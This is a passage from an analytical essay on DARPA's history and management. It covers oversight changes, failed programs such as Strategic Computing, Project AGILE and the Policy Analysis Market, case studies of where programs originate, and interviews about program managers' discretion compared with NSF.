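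Congress began to tighten this arrangement during the Vietnam War with the 1969 Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The amendment did not last long, but it changed how managers worked. Roberts had to produce more paperwork and take on more development projects, and he rewrote his requests to Congress to stress military uses. He said that his budget for basic research survived and that he gained money for applied work, but others felt the change more. The National Research Council thinks the amendment and the mood behind it gave defense research less time to pay off.

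George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, pushed much harder. That April, Licklider, who was running IPTO again, sent leading researchers a long, worried message. It survives in SAILDART (1975), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Licklider told them that Heilmeier's basic question about any project was who in the defense department needed it and would fund it now. ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI over ten years, and Heilmeier wanted to know what national defense had gained. His list of useful things IPTO could do began with getting computers to read Morse code through noise.

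Licklider thought this would sacrifice large advances for small ones, but he conceded that his office had always had weak links to the people in the department who were supposed to use its results. He also feared that Heilmeier would replace him with someone focused on applications. Until then, IPTO's directors had chosen their own successors. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Heilmeier picked the next one himself and withdrew the office director's freedom to develop basic research programs.

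The pressure eased after Heilmeier left in 1977. His successor, Robert Fossum, wanted Kahn to run IPTO and agreed to Kahn's condition that DARPA spend more on basic computing research. So freedom at DARPA has depended a good deal on who the director is.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 was harder to reverse. It made DARPA open far more of its contracts to formal competition, and managers had to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait 30 days for bids. Roland and Shiman considered the most harmful rule to be the one that limited contact between managers and possible contractors. Managers had planned their programs by talking to the people who might do the work, and those people were now legally competitors. Awards that had taken days or weeks increasingly took months.

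Managers disagreed about how much this mattered. Paul Losleben complained that he had twice his earlier budget and was accomplishing less. Ronald Ohlander, whose budget rose from $14 million to $55 million, thought the extra money made up for the extra paperwork. To recover some of the freedom that the law had taken away, another manager, Stephen Squires, devised a looser way of asking for proposals. It developed into the broad agency announcement, which DARPA uses today and which now looks like a basic part of its model.

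Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, tightened control from inside the agency. Azoulay and colleagues report that he made more use of go/no-go milestones, targets that end a project if the team misses them. University researchers' share of DARPA's funding fell by half during this period, while the total stayed constant. Tether also often refused to start a program until one of the armed services had formally promised to keep funding it if it worked. Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham note in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (2019) that his close supervision raised the question of whether managers or the director should lead the agency. Even so, Geoff Ling's program on prosthetic arms that connect to the nervous system, which Gilliam considers one of DARPA's most ambitious ever, began under Tether.

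Licklider's office and the ARPANET, the successes that DARPA's admirers cite most, came from a much looser arrangement than today's. A foundation that copied DARPA's current rules would not be copying the conditions that produced those successes. This doesn't show that looser is better, since Kahn and Cerf worked on TCP/IP throughout Heilmeier's stricter management, and DARPA also developed stealth aircraft in the 1970s. Computing was also unusually easy for one person to oversee in 1962, when a manager could know most of the leading researchers personally.

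### What the histories cannot show

After carefully studying the record of federally funded computing research for the National Research Council, the economist Paul David concluded that the government could be very good at picking winners. He told Washington Technology (*NRC Break From Past Produces Payoff*, 1999) that it did this by recruiting talented research leaders and supporting them for a long time, rather than by choosing technologies. This is close to the argument for trusting individual grantmakers, but David was studying a field already known to have succeeded.

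Suppose two agencies each run a hundred programs, and one has ten great successes while the other has three. Histories of each agency's three best programs will be equally impressive. Both will feature confident managers who overruled doubters, because almost any new technology has doubters, but they will leave out the managers who overruled doubters and were wrong. ARPA had some managers like that in the same years. Its Vietnam program, Project AGILE, had wide discretion and did a lot of harm.

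The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), a chapter of the same report, acknowledges that it teaches by selected examples. It calls the benefits of research funding difficult or even impossible to measure. New knowledge is hard to count, results may take decades to reach a product, and some results are useless until another technology advances. Azoulay and colleagues add that an agency looking for one-in-a-thousand ideas can't tell from a few years of results how often it finds them.

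Credit for a success is also hard to divide. Baran, Davies, Clark, Taylor, Roberts, Kahn, Cerf, the engineers at BBN and NSF all have some claim to credit for the Internet. Much of the account of Roberts's decisions comes from Roberts himself. Researchers could check such memories against DARPA's own files, but as of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics, Roland and Shiman, who had ever had internal access to the agency's archives. They used that access to study Strategic Computing, DARPA's machine intelligence program of the 1980s.

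A fair test would count every program that ARPA's managers started in some period, including the forgotten ones, and compare the results with another funder's. NSF funded computing by peer review in the same years, but the two agencies differed in more than how they chose projects. NSF spent heavily on computing centers for universities and mostly supported individual researchers, while Taylor could not remember IPTO ever funding a single person's work. ARPA could also concentrate its money on a few strong universities, while NSF had to spread its grants around the country. If ARPA got more for its money, the reason might be its managers' judgment, its preference for large teams, or its freedom to ignore geography.

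## Histories of DARPA's failures

Some of DARPA's failures are much worse than others, though its admirers usually accept that most of its programs fail and take this as a sign that it aims high. In the simplest kind of failure, the agency bets on a technology that turns out not to work, and loses its money. A program can also fail because its champion leaves and nobody else wants it. And a program can hurt people who had nothing to do with it, whether or not the technology works. Four of DARPA's failed or cancelled programs are documented well enough to show which of these happened and who stopped the work.

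### Speech Understanding Research

In 1971, while Larry Roberts was running IPTO, a group of scientists recommended a five-year program to get computers to understand connected speech, in which people run their words together as they normally do. Hardly anyone had tried this. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the specific targets the group set. A system had to handle many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within a narrow task and a restricted grammar. It had to get the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time, using about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

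ARPA funded speech understanding research at Carnegie Mellon University, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and elsewhere. BBN's *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976) puts one of the firm's two-year contracts at $1,041,261. The best result came from Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon and first demonstrated in September 1976. They stored every sentence that the grammar allowed, with its pronunciations, as a path through one large network. Harpy compared incoming sounds with these paths and kept only the most promising paths at each step. On a document retrieval task with 1,011 words, it got the meaning wrong 5 percent of the time and ran about ten times faster than the targets required.

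Reddy calls the speech program one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. He was describing his own work, but the numbers support his claim. By contrast, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that George Heilmeier drastically cut funding for speech research because it had missed its benchmarks, and that DARPA had withdrawn all support from the field by 1976.

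The accounts of missed benchmarks don't name them. Since Harpy met the written targets, the dispute was probably about whether those targets were worth meeting. Harpy could only recognize sentences that fitted its grammar, and it relied on sound templates made for each speaker. A director who wanted a system an officer could simply talk to would not have been impressed. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, was meant to handle sentences outside a fixed grammar, but it got the meaning wrong 16 percent of the time even with Harpy's grammar.

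This is in tension with Heilmeier's own view that a program should have to pass "exams", because the researchers passed a precise exam that experts had set five years earlier and their sponsor still treated the program as a failure.

In hindsight, DARPA also seems to have abandoned its 1971 speech recognition program too early. In 1974 a Carnegie Mellon system called Dragon became the first to apply a Markov model, a statistical way of finding the likeliest sequence of sounds and words, to connected speech. Researchers used related models successfully in the 1980s, when DARPA was funding speech research again. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognize a 1,000-word vocabulary with 95 percent accuracy, whoever was speaking.

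### Strategic Computing

That later speech research was part of a much bigger program. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) set out the plan for it and promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Robert Kahn, who then ran IPTO, wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together, so that each would support the next and together they would produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. The plan also promised three products: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

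The products were the idea of Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought it foolish to promise specific applications of unpredictable research, while Cooper thought this was the only way to get the money. Cooper was right about how to get money from Washington. The program cost $1,000,417,775.68 over its life, a figure Roland and Shiman compiled from accounts Roland obtained through a freedom of information request.

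Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had hired to carry out the plan. DARPA had seven directors during the program, one of them acting. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long.

Saul Amarel, who took over from Kahn, spent much of his two years defending the budget. In 1986 his office's share of the program fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million, because Congress was cutting the deficit and DARPA's deputy leadership preferred to spend money on armored warfare. Amarel's successor, Jack Schwartz, objected to the program's approach, comparing it to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it against the current. He wanted DARPA to wait, like a surfer, for a technology that already had momentum, and he didn't think AI did.

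Schwartz went around the country making researchers justify their funding. One remembered having to stand at the far end of a hotel dining hall and make his case in 15 minutes or less. Schwartz ended the driverless vehicle program, and his office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

Schwartz argued in 1987 that expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, worked through clever programming for narrow problems, without any general principle behind them. He seems to have been right. DARPA had hired two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general-purpose software for making expert systems. The plan called for systems with 30,000 rules that could work through 12,000 rules a second. Both companies ended up building custom systems for individual customers.

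The driverless vehicle failed partly for a different reason. Gilliam explains that the main contractor, Martin Marietta, pressed DARPA for specific intermediate benchmarks and then met them with as little new technology as it could. Many university researchers wrote vision software that was interesting as research but often did not work in a vehicle. DARPA dropped Martin Marietta after the first phase, and Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute continued the work.

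Stephen Squires, who joined as a program manager and was still at DARPA ten years later, came closest to being a lasting champion of the program. But he cared increasingly about computer speed for its own sake. He backed machines that split a problem among thousands of processors, although many AI problems were hard to split. In May 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, criticized DARPA for neglecting software and for not buying major new machines from the rivals of two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. By the time the program ended on June 30, 1993, DARPA had moved its effort to a new program in high performance computing, and Roland and Shiman say that only the accountants noticed the end. Squires lost his job in August.

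DARPA's Strategic Computing program produced a good deal of useful work. Its speech and language research met or exceeded its goals. A navy planning system did in 90 minutes what had taken the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the program had helped about 120 people earn master's degrees and 100 earn doctorates. Its defenders also argue that DART, a program for planning military transport, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without testing it, but they conclude that DARPA probably spent the money at least as well as most government research programs. Their conclusion is fairly credible because, although DARPA commissioned their history, it withdrew its funding before they had finished.

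In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing, Gwern suggests that many of the program's goals were out of reach because they were attempted too early. If so, steadier leadership would not have produced machine intelligence either. But turnover probably made the loss larger than necessary. The plan only made sense if the faster computers ran the AI software and the AI software drove the vehicles, but each new leader funded the part he believed in. A fixed term suits a program that one person can finish or close down, whereas Strategic Computing needed successive leaders to keep to the same plan for ten years.

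### Project AGILE

In June 1961 William Godel, ARPA's deputy director, flew to Saigon with $18,000 for a secret project. The money was a down payment on a center to develop technology for fighting communist insurgents in the jungle. The US government expected to allocate an initial $20 million to the center, which was the start of Project AGILE. Weinberger's *The Imagineers of War* places the project near the center of the agency's history, though official accounts mostly leave Godel out.

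AGILE grew to employ hundreds of people across Southeast Asia. Godel brought over the rifle that became the American infantry's standard M16. His program also introduced chemical defoliants to Vietnam, including Agent Orange, which caused illness and death among Vietnamese and Americans. It supported a plan to move peasants into fortified "strategic hamlets", and the plan failed badly. It also paid for social science meant to explain why people joined the insurgency. *The Best-Laid Schemes* (Deitchman 1976) describes the government's attempts at such research from the inside, and the publisher's summary calls them a fiasco.

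According to Bonvillian and colleagues, ARPA's directors had little access to Project AGILE and knew little about what it was doing. They quote Weinberger's judgment that Godel ran it "as his own covert operations shop". Richard Van Atta, in his review of her book, "Histories of an Innovation Icon" (*Issues in Science and Technology*), finds amateurism and even corruption in the program. But Godel was not acting against his government's wishes, since President Kennedy wanted a new way to fight communism in Southeast Asia, and Godel went to Saigon to win over South Vietnam's president. As deputy director, he also had far more power than any program manager has today, so AGILE is better evidence about unsupervised leaders than about the program manager's job.

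ARPA took about ten years to end AGILE. In 1965 the deputy secretary of defense, Cyrus Vance, wanted to abolish ARPA. John Foster, who became the Pentagon's head of research that year, was unhappy with how the agency ran AGILE and forced changes. Eberhardt Rechtin, whom Foster relied on to clean up the agency from 1967, supported the program's purpose but was disappointed by its results. The next director, Stephen Lukasik, thought the program was an embarrassment and closed it in the early 1970s.

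AGILE's defenders point out that Lukasik moved parts of the program into a new Tactical Technology Office, which later worked on stealth aircraft, precision weapons and drones. Another review, The Strategy Bridge's *The People Who Invented the Internet*, reports Weinberger's argument that DARPA's leaders thought they could turn their counterinsurgency technology against the Soviet Union. The reviewer finds her claim that DARPA brought about the precision weapons of the 1980s interesting but largely unexplained. Even if she is right, the agency could have developed drones without spraying forests or moving villages.

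Weinberger also argues that the ARPANET and AGILE had the same origin: in both cases, officials took on a large problem without peer review or the usual oversight. Godel approved the agency's first study of computer networks and paid for it from his Vietnam budget. Van Atta thinks AGILE matters less than Weinberger does, because it became less and less relevant to the agency's work. He is probably right about today's DARPA, but less so about the 1960s, when the agency also started the ARPANET.

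### Total Information Awareness and the Policy Analysis Market

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, DARPA put John Poindexter in charge of a new Information Awareness Office. Poindexter was a retired admiral notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales in the 1980s. His best-known program, Total Information Awareness, aimed to build systems that could search commercial databases about millions of Americans for patterns of terrorist activity. Many people saw this as mass surveillance. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, but as Robert Looney recounts, Congress moved to scale it back early in 2003.

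The office had also taken over some research on prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price reflects how likely traders think the event is. Hanson, one of the researchers, describes the project in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. The Policy Analysis Market was to cover eight countries in the Middle East. Traders would forecast conditions such as military activity, political instability and economic growth in each country every quarter. They would also forecast combinations of events, and might estimate how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighboring countries.

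In an early trial, a dozen students trading with real money made only about a dozen trades over several days. The team then tested new designs in the laboratory, where groups of six traders set 255 prices in five minutes, and chose the most accurate design. It planned to give 100 testers $100 each in September 2003 and open the market to the public in January 2004, with bets limited to a few tens of dollars.

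On July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce DARPA's online futures market. The project's website had listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as examples of possible bets. The next day, newspapers called the market "grotesque" and "unbelievably stupid", according to *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004). By the end of that day, the Pentagon had cancelled it. Senator John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had telephoned the program's director himself, according to *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* (Mark, 2003).

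Politicians and reporters usually gave the project's cost as $8 million. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) explains that this was what the Pentagon had planned to spend through 2005. Based on Hanson's figures, the two main contractors had probably spent only about $1 million by the time the project ended.

Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks, and that nobody in Congress asked the researchers whether this was true or whether they could drop the offensive parts. DARPA did not defend the researchers. His complaint about the process is fair, but the senators' concern had a basis. The examples were on the website, and DARPA had told Congress in May that such markets might predict a biological attack on Israel. The Senate had also already voted to remove all funding from the DARPA office that ran both the market and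 Total Information Awareness, because of the latter program. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003) presents the market's cancellation as a step towards closing Total Information Awareness.

Poindexter resigned, and within about two months all of the office's research had ended. Congress had stopped a program that the public knew about, but the data-mining technology people objected to survived in agencies that work in secret. Issues in Science and Technology reports that DARPA passed it to the intelligence agencies, particularly the National Security Agency.

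### Which failures a tolerance for risk excuses

Hits-based giving depends on failed grants losing no more than they cost. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million each, and one produces $50 million worth of good while the other nine achieve nothing. The funder has spent $10 million to get $50 million worth of good, and has no reason to regret the nine. But if one of those nine also does $100 million worth of damage, the funder would have done better to keep the money. The people harmed also usually neither agreed to the risk nor benefit from the success.

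By this reasoning, the speech program, the expert systems and the driverless vehicle were excusable failures. The spending on the Policy Analysis Market was excusable too, since $1 million was a small price for finding out whether such a market could work, though its cancellation meant that nobody found out. But failures become expensive when someone else puts much more money into the idea. In the late 1990s DARPA and the army began planning to replace tanks with a network of robots and sensors, and the army rushed the idea into development. The secretary of defense cancelled the program in 2009, after the army had spent more than $18 billion.

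A program's failure is harder to excuse when it loses its champion than when its goal is technically impossible. If Strategic Computing had failed only because machine intelligence was impossible in the 1980s, DARPA would at least have learned that. But DARPA also lost money because each leader abandoned the previous leader's plan, and it learned very little about AI from that loss. A funder can reduce this kind of loss by choosing programs short enough for one manager to finish, or by finding a successor before the manager leaves.

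No number of successes elsewhere makes AGILE an acceptable loss. Total Information Awareness is a less clear case, because Congress intervened before anyone could say how much harm it would do, but it posed the same kind of danger. An agency that is proud of failing can mistake harm for a lost bet. Charles Herzfeld, ARPA's director during part of AGILE, later called AGILE "an abysmal failure, a glorious failure". "Abysmal" is right, but "glorious" suits a lost bet, such as a rocket that blows up on the launch pad, and not a program that did harm.

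### Who stopped them

None of these programs was ended by the person running it. Heilmeier, the agency's director, cut off the speech research. Strategic Computing's AI work ended because of budget cuts by Congress and an office director who had never believed in it. AGILE ended after pressure from the Pentagon's head of research and two changes of director, and the Senate forced Poindexter's programs to end. In the two cases that involved harm to outsiders, the pressure came from outside the agency.

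Managers do sometimes give up on their own work. Squires, for example, closed weaker projects when his budget shrank in 1986, in what he called a "ruthless triage". Historians also have little to write about when a manager quietly ends a bad program in its second year, so famous failures will mostly be ones that somebody else had to stop. Still, the cases suggest that managers are better at cutting projects within a program than at deciding that the program itself is a mistake.

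The outside checks were not very good either. They took a decade to end AGILE, which was doing serious harm, but only a day to end a betting market that had not opened. Secrecy is probably a large part of the reason, since AGILE was classified and the market had a website. DARPA has also sometimes avoided scrutiny on purpose. The Strategy Bridge repeats a story about officials who fitted a building with a trailer hitch so they could call it temporary and avoid congressional oversight of its construction. Looney thinks the agency's low profile has mostly protected it from inaccurate scare stories, but it also protects bad programs.

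The weak version of the argument from DARPA depends on "reasonable checks" to limit the damage. The Pentagon and Congress oversaw ARPA throughout, but Project AGILE still ran for about ten years.

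## What interviews and case studies show about who decides

The defense analyst Richard Van Atta studied the origins of nine DARPA programs and found that in most of them the idea came from someone other than the program manager, though he also told Congress that nobody tells a DARPA program manager what to do. Other researchers who interviewed DARPA's managers and the scientists they fund also describe a job that depends heavily on other people.

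### Where nine programs came from

Cheney and Van Atta (2019) wrote the case studies in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* for a Japanese government agency that wanted to know how DARPA picks its topics. For most of the nine, they relied on a single interview and published histories, some of which Van Atta had helped write.

| Program | Source of the idea | Who had it | What the program manager did |
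|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue, a prototype stealth aircraft | Military | Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official in charge of air warfare programs | Ken Perko collected companies' designs and helped choose Lockheed |
| Assault Breaker, a system for hitting distant tanks with guided weapons | Military and office director | A study panel set up to find alternatives to nuclear strikes; Robert Moore, an office director, made a program of it | Leland Strom contributed one of the main concepts |
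| Amber, the drone that led to Predator | Outside engineer | Abraham Karem, an aircraft designer | The manager Karem approached did not pursue it |
| Optoelectronics, which sent several wavelengths of light down one fiber | Researchers and manager | Company researchers, who had considered it since the mid-1970s | Andrew Yang proposed spending new money from Congress on it |
| High Definition Systems, for better display screens | Director | Craig Fields | Marko Slusarczuk widened the program and chose what to fund |
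| Spintronics, for magnetic computer memory | Manager | Stuart Wolf | Wolf conceived and ran it |
| Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), the AI program behind Siri | Director and office director | Tony Tether and Ron Brachman | David Gunning arrived after the proposals had come in |
| Topological Data Analysis, for finding patterns in huge data sets | Researcher | Gunnar Carlsson, a Stanford mathematician | Douglas Cochran paid for a first study, and Benjamin Mann built the full program |
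| Revolutionizing Prosthetics, for better artificial arms | Manager | Geoffrey Ling, an army doctor | Ling created and ran it |

Only Wolf and Ling clearly had the main idea for their own programs, and Tether was also pressing for a prosthetics program. The military ideas came more from Pentagon officials and advisers than from the armed services. The Air Force saw little value in a stealthy attack plane and agreed to support one only if the money didn't come out of its existing programs.

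PAL differs most from the usual picture of DARPA. Tether wanted computers that could reason and learn from experience, and he hired Brachman to run an office with that aim. Brachman consulted AI researchers, and they settled on a virtual assistant that would combine speech, planning, learning and other abilities. Tether rejected the first 20-page proposal and demanded that every part of the project focus on learning. DARPA hired Gunning to manage the program only after this, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's claim that no program starts until a capable manager wants to run it. The research institute SRI later used the technology to develop Siri and spun it off as a company, which Apple bought.

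Azoulay and colleagues identify four elements of the ARPA model, one of which is that program managers, not the leadership, come up with programs. The cases also count against this element. But there are only nine cases, and Cheney and Van Atta picked programs they could easily learn about. Many of these date from two unusual periods. From 1988 to about 1996, Congress and the White House pushed DARPA to help American industry, and from 2001 Tether directed a great deal himself. The sample therefore probably overstates how often ideas come from above the program managers.

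Cheney and Van Atta think the familiar model, in which the manager starts and drives a program, fits DARPA's science offices much better than its systems offices. Spintronics, Topological Data Analysis and Revolutionizing Prosthetics began in the Defense Sciences Office, which works closest to basic research. The stealth aircraft, Assault Breaker and Amber came from an office that builds military systems. Cheney and Van Atta advise imitators to let the director and the office directors choose how programs start, which is not quite the same as trusting managers.

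Wolf, who started more programs than anyone else in the study, is an awkward example for people who attribute DARPA's success to its fixed terms. He stayed for 12 years, about three times the normal term, because successive directors renewed his appointment. He drew many of his ideas from a long career at the Naval Research Laboratory. A strict limit would have prevented most of his programs, though one exceptional manager doesn't prove that longer terms are better.

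### When one person overruled another

Slusarczuk's display program is the best example in the nine cases of a manager choosing better than a committee. Its 1989 call for proposals drew 87 responses. Reviewers from the army, navy and air force recommended three kinds of screen, and each service tended to favor technology it was already involved with. The reviewers rejected a Texas Instruments proposal to project images with tiny digital mirrors. Slusarczuk read the proposals himself, asked another DARPA manager for an opinion, and funded the mirrors along with the reviewers' three choices. Cheney and Van Atta report that 80 percent of movie theaters and half of all electronic projectors came to use the technology.

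This grant fits the argument from DARPA, since a committee turned it down and a well-placed individual saved it. But the story comes from Slusarczuk, who had unusual freedom. He said he faced no reviews or fixed milestones, and once briefed the secretary of defense without clearing it with anyone at DARPA. He thought that would be very unlikely today.

In the case of Predator, however, DARPA's director made the key decision. In 1978, Karem brought his idea for a long-endurance drone to a program manager, who wasn't interested. Robert Fossum, the agency's director, heard the presentation, overruled the manager and paid for the work from his own office's funds. Karem's design eventually became Predator, which American forces used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the manager's decision had stood, DARPA would probably have missed one of its best-known successes.

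Both ideas survived because someone else could still approve them after the first judges had rejected them. That supports having several people who can each approve a grant more strongly than it supports relying on any one of them.

### Managers as builders of research networks

If managers often don't supply the idea, their skill is less obvious. Erica Fuchs, who studies technology policy at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the most influential answer in a 2010 study that Bonvillian and colleagues reprint. Between September 2006 and October 2008, she interviewed about fifty people, including DARPA managers, office directors, professors and company researchers. All had worked on a group of semiconductor technologies that one DARPA office funded. She found some interviewees by asking earlier ones whom else to talk to, and checked the names against DARPA's archives.

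One manager told her how he came to fund chips that mix silicon with germanium. A UCLA researcher showed him a graph with two data points, which suggested that the mixture's electrical properties changed in a useful way. The manager wanted a third data point, and the researcher faxed it the next day and got a small grant. The manager then called a scientist at IBM, found that the company had noticed the same thing, and gave IBM about $2 million. He may have been the only person who knew what all of these researchers were doing.

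In Fuchs's account, a manager's influence comes from this knowledge. Researchers tell managers their best ideas because managers have money. Managers look for themes that several people are working on. They also make the teams present their work to one another, which gets leading scientists to share results they would normally keep within their own institutions. A DARPA grant then serves as an endorsement. One manager said it helped persuade IBM to spend its own money, and a professor said NSF funding usually follows in "a second wave".

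Fuchs's interviewees disagreed about where the ideas came from. A former office director said everything depended on a manager with a passion for an idea, while researchers said the ideas were theirs and the managers supplied money and legitimacy. Fuchs concludes that managers need vision but not necessarily ideas of their own. Her later slides, *ARPA*, describe the manager as the central point to which ideas flow.

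If she is right, a foundation would need to copy more than the freedom to choose grants. It would also have to give its program officers time to visit researchers and some way to bring grantees together. An officer who approved applications alone from a desk would have DARPA-like authority without the knowledge needed to use it well.

That knowledge depends on researchers trusting the manager. Several academics told Fuchs that while Tether was director, they had shared a new idea with a manager, expecting funding, and later found that DARPA had paid a large contractor to pursue it. She could not confirm these stories, but researchers who believe them have good reason to withhold new ideas, and hearing those ideas is the main advantage of a manager's job.

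Tether also changed whom managers brought together. Before 2001 they mostly connected leading individual scientists, and afterwards they worked more with teams led by established companies. Their methods stayed much the same, which suggests that these methods can persist under a controlling director. Still, Fuchs studied one office in one industry, and a manager of military aircraft programs might work differently.

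In *An organizational perspective to funding science*, Colatat (2015) combined 39 interviews with records of inventions that researchers had reported to MIT. He used the records to test whether DARPA funding led inventors to work with new people. The records are a useful check on what managers say about themselves because they don't depend on anyone's memory. But new collaborations may not lead to better research, so even a large effect wouldn't show whether DARPA's managers had backed better work.

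### The surprising freedom of NSF managers

Colatat also worked with Piore and Reynolds on a broader comparison, *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (2015). They asked DARPA for data and for names so that they could choose interviewees at random. The agency refused, so they began with researchers at MIT, where the study was based, and people those researchers recommended. They report interviewing 22 MIT faculty members and 12 current or former program managers and officials. Their breakdown by agency (14 from DARPA, eight from NSF and five from the National Institutes of Health) adds up to 27, which matches neither number.

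Their most useful finding is about NSF, where a panel of experts ranks the proposals but the program manager can fund one out of order by writing a justification and getting a supervisor's approval. NSF emphasizes this option when training new managers, though they may not use it often. Most of the MIT researchers didn't know that NSF managers had so much discretion.

So comparing DARPA with NSF does not isolate the effect of having an individual decide instead of a committee. NSF managers could depart from the panel's ranking more often, and Piore and colleagues think they hold back mainly because they share the panel's idea of good science. They come from the same disciplines as the reviewers and see their job as keeping those disciplines healthy, so giving managers like these more authority might change very little.

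One MIT professor who had sat on NSF panels said he and his colleagues could pick out the risky, original research that DARPA likes if NSF asked them to. The study did not test this claim. If he is right, a funder could get bolder grants just by telling its reviewers to look for them, which would be much easier than finding exceptional grantmakers.

NSF managers also help researchers find money elsewhere, which was important for Topological Data Analysis. NSF had funded Carlsson's pure mathematics, and Mann, who was working there at the time, invited him to give a lecture at NSF on its possible uses. Mann arranged for Cochran to come over from DARPA and listen. Cochran liked the idea, and later used the prospect of a larger program to tempt Mann to DARPA. Because both agencies contributed to this success, it would be misleading to credit it only to DARPA's way of choosing research.

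The MIT researchers all enjoyed working with DARPA. They liked meeting people from other fields, and several said these meetings had changed the direction of their research. They found applying to NSF a chore, and many complained that they practically had to do the research before asking for money to do it. But they trusted NSF to keep paying, whereas DARPA could end a contract while a graduate student was halfway through a thesis. DARPA also required quarterly reports, which were often due before people doing basic research had any results. Almost everyone in the group had received DARPA money, so we can learn little from the study about how people DARPA turns down see the agency.

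Piore and colleagues also found that DARPA managers get a good deal of help from consulting firms, whose staff often work with the agency for many years and include some former managers. These contractors train new managers, advise them on designing programs, and remember what DARPA has tried before. Piore and colleagues therefore think much of the agency's famous flexibility is an illusion, because temporary employees hold the formal power while long-serving contractors keep the agency running. A foundation that hired one brilliant grantmaker and expected DARPA's results would be overlooking this support.

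DARPA often sets its contractors targets they almost certainly can't reach. When a team misses one, the manager and the team discuss whether the target made sense and may change it. This would help explain Benjamin Reinhardt's estimate that DARPA ends only 10 percent of projects early. Changing targets also makes success hard to measure, since a project whose target has changed has neither met the original nor clearly failed.

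The paper includes data on outside grants and contracts at MIT between 1997 and 2008. About 13 percent of DARPA awards led to a patent, compared with 3 percent of NSF awards. The paper concludes that DARPA did better than every other agency on all its measures, but its figures don't quite show that. DARPA spent $7.1 million for each patent, while NSF spent $6.5 million. The average DARPA award was about $2.1 million, almost four times as large as the average NSF award, so it isn't surprising that more of DARPA's awards produced something.

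DARPA supported more startups per dollar than NSF, with one for every $55 million spent compared with one for every $84 million. But each agency had supported only 20, and we would expect an agency that aims to develop new technology to produce more companies than one that mainly supports academic disciplines. We can't tell from any of this whether DARPA's managers chose better than a panel would have from the same proposals.

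### What a former manager regrets

Joshua Elliott, who managed programs at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, describes the job in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. Candidates pitch a program at their job interview, but he estimates that nine times out of ten they end up changing it or doing something else. DARPA's hiring decision is therefore mostly a judgment about the person. He says the agency traditionally looked for ambitious ideas, drive and an ability to communicate, and gave little thought to whether candidates had ever managed anyone.

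He came to think this mattered. His regrets were mostly about management. He was slow to learn how much attention people and teams need, and he took on too many programs at once. He said things get missed when a manager has eight programs and is trying to hand over fourteen technologies. Managers have a strong incentive to take on too much, because they are ambitious and know they will soon have to leave.

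Elliott also described a technical bet that went wrong. Over about four years, he put $10 million to $12 million into software that used older language-processing methods to extract causes and effects from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the whole system with one, which worked as well on the first attempt and sometimes much better. He thinks the plan was reasonable when he proposed it, but he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. He deserves credit for dropping his own system, and his decision shows why a funder might want someone close to the work who can change course quickly.

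His main criticism of DARPA is that it relies too much on "magic", by which he means the belief that smart people with big budgets will produce great things without much thought about incentives, personal ambition or how the institution works. Rules pile up until somebody removes them, which can take decades. He wanted DARPA to write down its principles and regularly check its procedures against them.

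### How little anyone knows about what works

Adam Russell, an anthropologist, had spent years as a program manager at IARPA and DARPA when the US health secretary asked him in May 2022 to help start ARPA-H, a health research agency modeled on DARPA. In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology (2023), he admits he had not realized how little anyone knew about what makes such an agency work. He found plenty of opinions, which he treats as untested predictions that "if you do x, you will get y".

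Many of the recommendations for running an ARPA combine conflicting goals. People advise an ARPA to kill lots of early ideas but avoid killing good ones by mistake, and to stay agile while building continuity. Such advice is hard to prove wrong because its supporters can explain any result afterwards. Similarly, Russell has seen that people sometimes use Heilmeier's questions to justify a choice they have already made by instinct.

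Russell guesses that an ARPA will do better by hiring curious people who move between fields than established experts, who may assume they already know what they need to. He presents this as an idea to test. It goes against a common argument for trusting grantmakers, that the person who knows a field best should decide. Some managers fit his description. Elliott trained as a particle physicist and never took a computer science class, and Slusarczuk had not worked on displays before he ran the display program. Wolf, however, was a leading expert in the field he funded, and a few cases can't settle the question.

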